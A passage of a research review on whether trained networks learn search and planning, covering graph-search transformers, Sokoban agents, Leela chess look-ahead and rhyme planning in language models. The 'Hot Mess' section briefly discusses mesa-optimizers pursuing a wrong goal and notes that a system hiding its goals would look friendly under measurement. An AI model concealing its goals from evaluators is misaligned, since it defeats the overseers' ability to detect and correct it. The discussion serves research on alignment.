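For longer paths, the network builds several chains at once. It stores the extra ones at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas, and joins chains that overlap. Replacing these stored chains with ones from other trees had little effect on performance for paths of up to five links but reduced it considerably for longer ones. For long paths, the network also favours children that have children of their own, a heuristic that helps because a path can't continue past a tip.

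The network learned a general procedure, with a heuristic as a fallback, but it did not learn search in the narrow sense. It can solve this search-like task without comparing routes because each node has at most one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a similar task for a one-layer transformer, which writes out the path one node at a time from goal to root and then reverses it.

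### Graphs with several ways back

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) removed this shortcut by using graphs in which a node can have several incoming links as well as several outgoing ones. The links are one-way and never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network must name the next node on any path between them.

The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a search must cover to tell the right path from the wrong ones. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong turn hits a dead end after two, the lookahead is two. Random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, so they also built a "balanced" set in which all lookaheads are equally common and the graphs are designed to make heuristics useless.

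One experiment trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. The network trained on random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five. The network trained on balanced graphs, with lookaheads up to 20, was nearly perfect on every test set. Another network, trained on lookaheads up to 12, also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but none longer.

To find out how the successful networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, noted which changes affected the answer, and traced what information each important operation used. In almost every example they found the same algorithm. The network stores, for each node, a set of other nodes that it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. If node 1 can reach node 3, and node 3 can reach node 5, the network adds node 5 to the set for node 1. This is the doubling shortcut described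 earlier for mazes, and the network applies it to all the nodes at once. (It can also run in the other direction, storing the nodes from which each node is reachable.)

The merges often joined smaller sets than they could have, because nothing in the network's training rewarded a longer reach. This explains why the network trained on up to 12 steps failed at step counts only slightly above 12.

This is much closer to search than climbing a tree is. The network works out where the available steps lead and uses that to pick one. It doesn't rank routes, because any path to the goal counts as correct. Finding the shortest or safest route would also require comparing paths.

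### What the failures show

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer networks on larger graphs, with 14 random starting points per graph size and 236 million examples per network. The share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a plateau sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how long they took to get past it.

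Letting the network take intermediate steps helped only somewhat. In one version, the network had to predict only the next move in a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the last untried branch. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

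Saparov and colleagues infer that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, but their experiments don't support so strong a claim. They show that small networks trained in one way often fail to learn the algorithm within a fixed number of examples. The successful networks described above had nearly four times as many examples, so some of the failed networks may only have needed more training. The researchers themselves suggest that much larger models, looped transformers or a curriculum of easier problems might do better.

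Theoretical work supports the suggestion about curricula. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that explores a tree one move at a time. After training on trees one level deep, the agent searches such trees almost perfectly, but on deeper trees its success rate falls exponentially with depth because it has not learned to back up from a node after trying all its children. Training on trees two levels deep teaches it to do this, and it then generalises to deeper trees.

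*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) extends depth-first search to general graphs with one-way edges. Two layers are enough to run it efficiently, and each further layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before a move. Gradient descent can find the two-layer version. Both proofs simplify the training: the first freezes most of the weights in its second stage, and the second keeps the first layer fixed throughout. They still show that transformers can learn to search, even if ordinary training often fails.

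### When harder examples favour heuristics

A network can also fail to search because another method does well on its training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a 20-node graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got every pair right when the graph was two separate ten-node chains.

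Ye and colleagues proved that each layer of a simplified transformer can triple the distance over which the network detects connections, because attention can join three stretches of path at once. With L layers the limit is 3^L steps. Two layers can therefore span nine steps, the length of a ten-node chain, so the chains were not too long for the networks.

Training graphs with paths longer than the limit encourage the network to learn a heuristic. The correct algorithm misses some connections in these graphs, so the network can reduce its loss by guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many links. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs within the limit strengthens the algorithm and suppresses this heuristic, while training on graphs beyond it does the opposite. When they removed the graphs with overlong paths, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned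 the algorithm.

This complicates the argument from varied tasks. More varied and difficult problems make search more valuable, but problems too deep for the network's search can push training towards heuristics instead. The theory may not be complete, though. Three layers should cover 27 steps, and no shortest path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19, yet adding layers while training on random graphs didn't help.

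### Programs written into the weights

Most of these studies start with a trained network and try to find out what it learned. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote two textbook algorithms directly into the weights of networks, a technique called neural compilation, and compared these networks with trained ones. They used graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly update each node's list using those of its neighbours.

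One of the compiled algorithms was breadth-first search. The other was Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest routes when links have different lengths. At each step, a node checks whether any neighbour offers a shorter route from the start:

new distance = the smallest value of (neighbour's distance + length of the link)

If one neighbour is 4 from the start and joined to the node by a link of length 3, and another is 5 from the start and joined by a link of length 1, Bellman-Ford compares the candidate routes, which total 7 and 6, and keeps the second. The compiled version needs only about 500 weights and four numbers per node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its route, and its own label.

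For training, Saldyt and Kambhampati used these two algorithms and depth-first search, on graphs of up to 16 nodes. All three reached about 99% on graph sizes they had trained on, but they differed greatly on larger ones:

| Algorithm | Average accuracy on larger graphs | Best run | Average when trained only on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
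| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% |

To explain this, they propose that gradient descent best learns shallow parallel algorithms, specifically those in the class NC. This class contains problems that many processors working together can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Breadth-first search is in NC, but computer scientists believe that depth-first search is not, because each move depends on everything the search has already visited.

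Depth-first search also has longer and more complicated intermediate steps than breadth-first search, so the experiments controlled for both differences. Making breadth-first search visit one neighbour at a time lowered its accuracy only to 92.9%. Simplifying the intermediate steps of depth-first search left its accuracy at 11.7%.

These controls are convincing evidence for the difference, but not for the general hypothesis, which Saldyt and Kambhampati call preliminary. They tested three algorithms on one kind of network, which updates every node at once and so has to leave most of its memory unchanged at each step to run depth-first search. The result may therefore reflect the architecture more than gradient descent. Still, it fits the transformer experiments, where the algorithms researchers recovered also ran across many positions in parallel. If the pattern holds more widely, a learned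 search within a single pass will probably be wide and shallow rather than a long exploration with backtracking.

Even the successful networks didn't closely follow the textbook algorithms. Their attention resembled the compiled version only in the early steps, and their predictions of the intermediate steps soon went wrong, although most final answers were right. Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their looped transformers, which reached the answer and stayed there when run for extra loops. A network that followed one arrow per loop would have moved past it. These mismatches don't rule out another form of search.

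The compiled programs were also unstable. When Saldyt and Kambhampati trained them further, average accuracy fell to about 81% in one case and 82% in the other, with large differences between runs. Abudy and colleagues' recurrent networks similarly drifted away from their short programs, so gradient descent may fail to keep a correct search algorithm as well as to find one.

### Imitating steepest descent

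Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained transformers to imitate an optimizer directly. The optimizer had to find the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets the bowl's shape, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. From any position, steepest descent takes a step of fixed length in the direction in which f falls fastest. The training data contained 20,000 such paths of 4,096 steps each. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million weights, read a position as a string of digits and predicted the next step. In the test, each one followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 different starting positions.

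The researchers divided the final error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the percentage of error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is the distance between the average endpoint and the target, and variance measures how widely the endpoints scatter around their average. In one dimension, with the target at 0, endpoints of 3 and 5 give a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 1, so error-incoherence is 6%. Endpoints of −4 and 6 give a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 25, so error-incoherence is 96%.

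Larger transformers had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so most of their remaining error was variance. The share of error due to variance also rose with the number of steps, although in small networks it levelled off once they got stuck. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over long sequences.

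The network doesn't meet the narrow definition of a mesa-optimizer, although the paper treats it as one. The bowl is always the same, so the network only has to map each position to a step, and it never compares positions. It takes repeated steps because its output is fed back in as input. In Demski's terms, this is closer to control than to selection.

The measure of variance is also open to question. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the scatter came from the different starting positions, not from random choices. If the starting positions lay evenly around the target and a network always stopped halfway to it, its bias would be zero and all its error would count as variance, even though it made the same mistake every time.

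Hägele and colleagues applied the same measure to language models answering questions and writing code. Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer, even among one model's answers to the same question. Size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

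### How rare are optimizers?

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency, building on an earlier "hot mess" theory by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its co-authors. A language model is a dynamical system, so its state changes from step to step according to a rule. Among all such systems, those that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero, so a system picked at random would almost certainly not be one. In a summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions in four dimensions and 10^20 in twenty, and the rule has to move the state towards the goal in every region.

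The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic have measure zero among possible systems, just as optimizers do. Training still produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random. This seems to refute the strong form of the argument. Counting regions separately also ignores that one short rule might cover them all. For example, steepest descent on a quadratic bowl needs only the symmetric matrix A and the vector b that define the bowl, which together contain 14 numbers in four dimensions and 230 in twenty. The weaker claim that optimizers don't appear without considerable effort still stands, but AI companies are making that effort.

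The essay's other main objection is to the word "incoherence". The measure is a share of the error and doesn't reflect the error's size, so a nearly perfect system can score as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that the small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. A reader added that good players often randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, which the measure could count as incoherence.

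In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and its summary now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. The claim about measure zero is still in the paper.

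David Johnston defended part of the original inference in the same discussion. He argued that if training tended to produce a capable planner before it settled the planner's goal, failures should look consistent, as if a competent system were pursuing the wrong goal. Bias that falls faster than variance is evidence against this, though Johnston considered it extremely weak. The essay's author answered that a system hiding its goals would look friendly during the measurements in either case.

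The steepest-descent experiment can't settle this because its training data contain only one target. A better test would train networks on paths that fit two targets, as in the mazes where every door is red, and then separate the targets to see which one the networks move toward and how reliably they reach it.

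## What game-playing networks learned

Researchers designed most of the tasks in the previous section so that search would be the natural solution. Games are a harder test of what training produces, because a network can play well by search, heuristics or a mixture of the two. The best-studied cases are a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and a much larger one that plays chess. Both represent future moves and use them to choose the current one, but the chess network sometimes finds the right move internally and then plays a different one.

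### An agent trained without a planner

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels by reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. It had no simulator of the game and no built-in planning algorithm. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each square and updates them using the neighbouring squares. The network runs the three layers three times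 before every move, for nine layers of computation in sequence, and its memory carries over to the next move.

| Network | Test levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory of earlier moves) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Recurrent, with a memory not laid out like the board | 5% | 74% |
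| I2A (simulates possible futures) | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC (built like a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (built like a dynamic-programming planner) | 12% | 56% |

The first network beat the last three even though they have the structure of a planning method built in and it doesn't. But the ResNet and the plain convolutional network also solved more than 90% of the levels, so a high score isn't evidence of planning.

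Guez and colleagues therefore also tested whether the network benefits from extra computation before its first move. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The recurrent network without a board-shaped memory did not improve. Standing still gives a network no new information, so the gain suggests that the network that improved builds up its answer over many steps.

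Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer that runs once per move. Extra capacity and depth had the opposite effect in the line-fitting experiments, where larger networks memorised more. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels provides a natural curriculum, in which easier levels prepare the agent for harder ones.

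### Plans inside the agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent of this kind. They gave every square two labels based on the agent's later moves: the direction from which the agent next stepped onto the square, and the direction in which it next pushed a box off it. Either label could also be "never".

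They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activations. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, but it did far better than a probe given what was on the square. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped. The network therefore stores each step of its plan in the activations for the square where that step will happen.

The maps usually showed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one or changed which box would go to which target. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

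To test whether the agent's plans caused its behavior, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections), each level with a short route and a long one. The agent could walk either route to reach the boxes in the first set, and push a box along either route to a target in the second. It normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Adding these vectors in the final layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of the first set and push a box along the long route in 80.6% of the second, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, where the probe's vectors succeeded in 56.2% of levels and random vectors in 31.5%.

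These were simple levels designed for the experiment. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what the agent did 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the experimenters tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually abandoned the worse plan and formed a better one.

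The plans and the benefit of thinking time appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given five steps to think. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, about 3.5% of training.

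Bush and colleagues may have found plans because they chose labels that look like plans. Du and Chung (2026) partly tested this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans, without telling them the original findings. (Chung also worked on the original study.) The teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, including most of those about probes, but missed that the network plans in two directions. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, but other research systems using the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings.

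### How the weights extend a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process in the weights. The network's three layers together store 96 numbers, which the researchers call channels, for each square. They found that 59 channels represent future movement, with about half representing a single direction and the rest combining several. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

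The network builds a route as follows:

1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate movement channels next to them.
2. Other weights extend these short pieces. An active "right" channel activates "right" on the next square to the right, if the route is growing forward from a box, or to the left, if it is growing backward from a target. Weaker weights produce turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
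3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The weights that extend routes also carry these back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The second step is part of a model of the game, because the weights encode where each push moves a box. The network learned this from rewards alone.

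Several experiments support the account. Wiping the stored values of 37 randomly chosen movement channels reduced the success rate by 41.3%, while wiping the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. In one large level, the activations for a route faded after it ran into a wall, and a route that worked replaced it. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they cut the weights between "down" and "right" in another level, two equally good routes both stayed active. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong allowed the network to solve a 40×40 level, sixteen times the area of its training levels. Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, had the same kinds of channels and weights.

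It is less clear whether the agent searches in the narrow sense. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't. They could not find a representation of a plan's value, and the levels where thinking time helped were not the ones where the A* algorithm had to examine more positions. The 2025 paper instead calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, because it builds competing routes, prunes bad ones and selects among the rest.

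The later evidence is stronger because it comes from the network's weights. The activations that decide between routes work partly like an objective, since targets count in favour of a route and obstacles count against it. But they don't measure a route's length, even though the agent loses points for every step. A shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So the agent does compare actual candidate routes, unlike the transformer that climbed trees, but it only loosely meets the 2019 requirement of an explicitly represented objective.

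### Paying for time to think

Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7% in the 2024 experiments, but performance dropped slightly with more than 16 steps. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only when it had thinking time. Without that time, it pushed the first box on those levels onto a target about four steps too early, before it had worked out the rest of the solution.

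The agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for each step. Most of these detours start within the first five steps of a level, and making the agent compute for six steps before moving eliminated about three-quarters of the early ones. Its plans improved about 60% faster during detours than at comparable moments. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more it replaced walking in circles, which is good evidence that most of the detours serve to give the agent more time.

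Thinking delays reward in Sokoban, as it does in Hanna and Corrado's analysis. They prove that an optimal policy never thinks, but the proof assumes that the policy can store a response for every situation. The Sokoban network can't do that, because it has only 1.29 million weights and the number of possible levels is vast. After 2 billion training steps, it was still delaying reward to think. Late in training, the benefit of extra thinking time stayed steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was learning better heuristics for when to think.

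### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. It generates training games by playing against itself. In each position, the search visits promising moves more often than others, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. This trains the network to predict the search's result in a single pass. The studies below examine the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

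Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested a chess-playing network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle had a single best line of play. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the stronger network's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the stronger network's activations from the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

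The square where a piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the change or the first move, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Cutting only the link between these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe could predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% in a network with random weights.

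Jenner and colleagues selected these puzzles to require calculation, and most begin with a sacrifice, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and alternative lines. Probes could decode the landing square of the fifth move and, much less accurately, that of the seventh move (the player's fourth). The results depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if the line led to checkmate. Another head in the same layer seemed to play a similar role in longer lines without checkmate.

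Cruz studied alternatives using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, to which the network gave similar probabilities. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. The network therefore seems to score each first move partly by what would follow, for both lines in the same pass. This is closer to search than an image classifier's scoring of labels, because each candidate is a sequence of moves. But weakening one of two options always makes the other more likely, so the experiment doesn't show a separate step that compares the lines. Cruz also acknowledges that the network may be using sophisticated pattern matching. For example, it might recognise a familiar combination as a whole without working through its moves.

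### When heuristics override look-ahead

Look-ahead can work correctly and still not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. They used a version of the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and sends the activations straight to the part of the network that outputs moves. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1670 after the second-last and 2268 after the last. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture in the early layers to a check in the middle layers, then to a quiet rook move in a later layer, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice.

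In many other puzzles, a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same basic filters. The researchers also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played, which shows that it could follow up the winning move. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

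To check whether a failure of look-ahead explained this, they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. The third move's landing square was still unusually important. Cutting the same link in layer 12 still reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting it lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore working and favouring the correct move, but something else outweighed it.

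The mistakes suggested a preference for safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The change often happened very late. After the last attention step, with only one feedforward block left, the network still solved 63.4% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then used hand-written scoring rules from an older version of Stockfish to measure how strongly each layer favoured moves that improve factors such as king safety. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

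They tested this explanation by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the activations. The most effective vector made the second-to-last layer put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the vector or its strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random vectors had much less effect.

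The 71.7% probably overstates how often a preference for safe moves overrode an answer that the network had already found. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement must come from making the network favour riskier moves in general, which helps because so many puzzles require sacrifices. Still, the large difference between the two rates and the evidence of working look-ahead support the view that, in many of the forgotten puzzles, the network had found the answer and a preference for safe moves overrode it.

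The training target does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. Leela's self-play search, when run on them, gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the target would have favoured the right move if these positions had appeared in training. The network's own estimate of who was winning also favoured the correct move over the one it chose in 97.0% of cases.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned to play safely because this usually works, and that it also does so in the rare positions where safe play fails. The last layer drops many correct moves but still raises the network's overall rating by about 600 points, which fits this explanation. The full engine can recover the dropped moves by searching, but it needs more search than it would using the second-last layer's suggestions.

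Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, though the researchers ran the causal tests on only one and did not determine exactly how it implements the preference for safety. Still, the result means that we can't infer from look-ahead inside a network that it controls the output, or from a wrong move that the network failed to look ahead.

### Planning-like behaviour without a known plan

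Othello is a simpler example of a network using heuristics. As Jenner and colleagues note, networks trained on sequences of Othello moves can learn to track the board, and the one described at the start of the report does so while relying on many brittle local rules. Predicting legal moves requires knowing where the pieces are now, but not where they will be several moves later, so a network trained on this task gains little from learning to look ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence about games where planning helps.

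In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96×96 grid where planning would help. The agents had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, while seeing only a 9×11 area around them. They had a recurrent memory but no explicit world model. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. An agent without recurrent memory did much worse.

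The researchers could also read an agent's position from its memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, and they interpret this as a capacity for planning. But reward alone did not produce this representation. They had also trained these agents to predict their own current position. Without that extra objective, the researchers could not read the position better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas.

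An agent with regular habits would also have a predictable future position. Unlike the Sokoban researchers, Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not change the represented position to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. The agents may plan, but they could also behave this way by remembering good places and using a rule to choose among them.

### Conditions that the positive cases share

The Sokoban and chess networks trained under similar conditions in several respects, but the ForageWorld agents shared some of them too:

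| | Sokoban agent | Chess network | ForageWorld agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied situations | 900,000 levels | Positions from self-play | Randomly generated arenas |
| Mistakes that can't be undone | Stuck boxes | Lost pieces | Death |
| Depth or memory | Nine layers per move, plus memory | 15 layers | Recurrent memory |
| Trained on search results | No | Yes | No |
| Causal evidence of look-ahead | Yes | Yes, in selected puzzles | Not tested |

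The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards alone, so a network doesn't need training on search results to learn to plan. Such training may still have helped the chess network.

Recurrence isn't necessary either. The chess network has none, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on Sokoban also represents a plan that affects its moves. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet. The network doesn't have to reuse weights within a move, either. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on medium-difficulty levels, agents with nine separate layers learned more slowly than agents with three layers run three times, but eventually solved more levels (94% against 91.5%).

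Recurrence also doesn't seem to be sufficient. The recurrent network without a board-shaped memory is the closest these studies come to a comparison agent that didn't plan, since it solved fewer levels and gained nothing from extra thinking time. But Guez and colleagues did not examine its internals, so it may have formed plans that extra time couldn't improve.

The roles of varied levels and irreversible moves are harder to separate. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but measured only how well the agents played. The later studies looked for plans in agents trained on the full set. A more direct test would train the same agent on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and use probes and interventions on each version. Another would let the player pull boxes as well as push them, so that it could undo its mistakes. If the agent still formed plans, irreversible moves would not be necessary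 for planning in Sokoban. For chess, researchers could train Leela's network to predict human moves instead of search results, then test whether the link in layer 12 still forms.

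## What language models learned

A language model could search inside a single pass through its layers or in its written reasoning. Written search is easy to see, but it may not determine the answer. Search inside a pass is hidden, so researchers have looked for it in tasks where a later word constrains earlier ones, such as writing rhyming verse.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke its activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

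When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. This is the same kind of causal evidence as the look-ahead experiments in chess. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

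### Two conditions for planning

Other studies had inferred planning from probes that could read a future word from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough. A probe could easily predict the future outputs of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but printing them takes no planning. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

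1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word later on, not just as the next token.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whichever city is the capital, so this probably meets only the first condition.

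Hanna and Ameisen's main test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" rather than "a" requires some information about the noun that comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always preferred "a", and the two in between did progressively better. The smaller models often computed the upcoming answer. In a similar test that required subtraction and a choice between "is" and "are", models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

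To find the plans, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce the output of each feedforward block from a small number of active features. They found features for planned words such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five in sentences the models had got wrong made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

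The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They seem to have much of the mechanism but use it unreliably, since far fewer planning features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

The plan must work partly through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature directly raises the probability of "an" because the two words go together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker.

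This is planning two words ahead. In a test over a longer distance, the models completed 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, mostly by looking back at the first line. Near the end of the second line, features that track the line's length made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

They then suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the originals.

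In a few exceptional cases, features promoted a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night", and larger models sometimes built the whole phrase around that word. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters.

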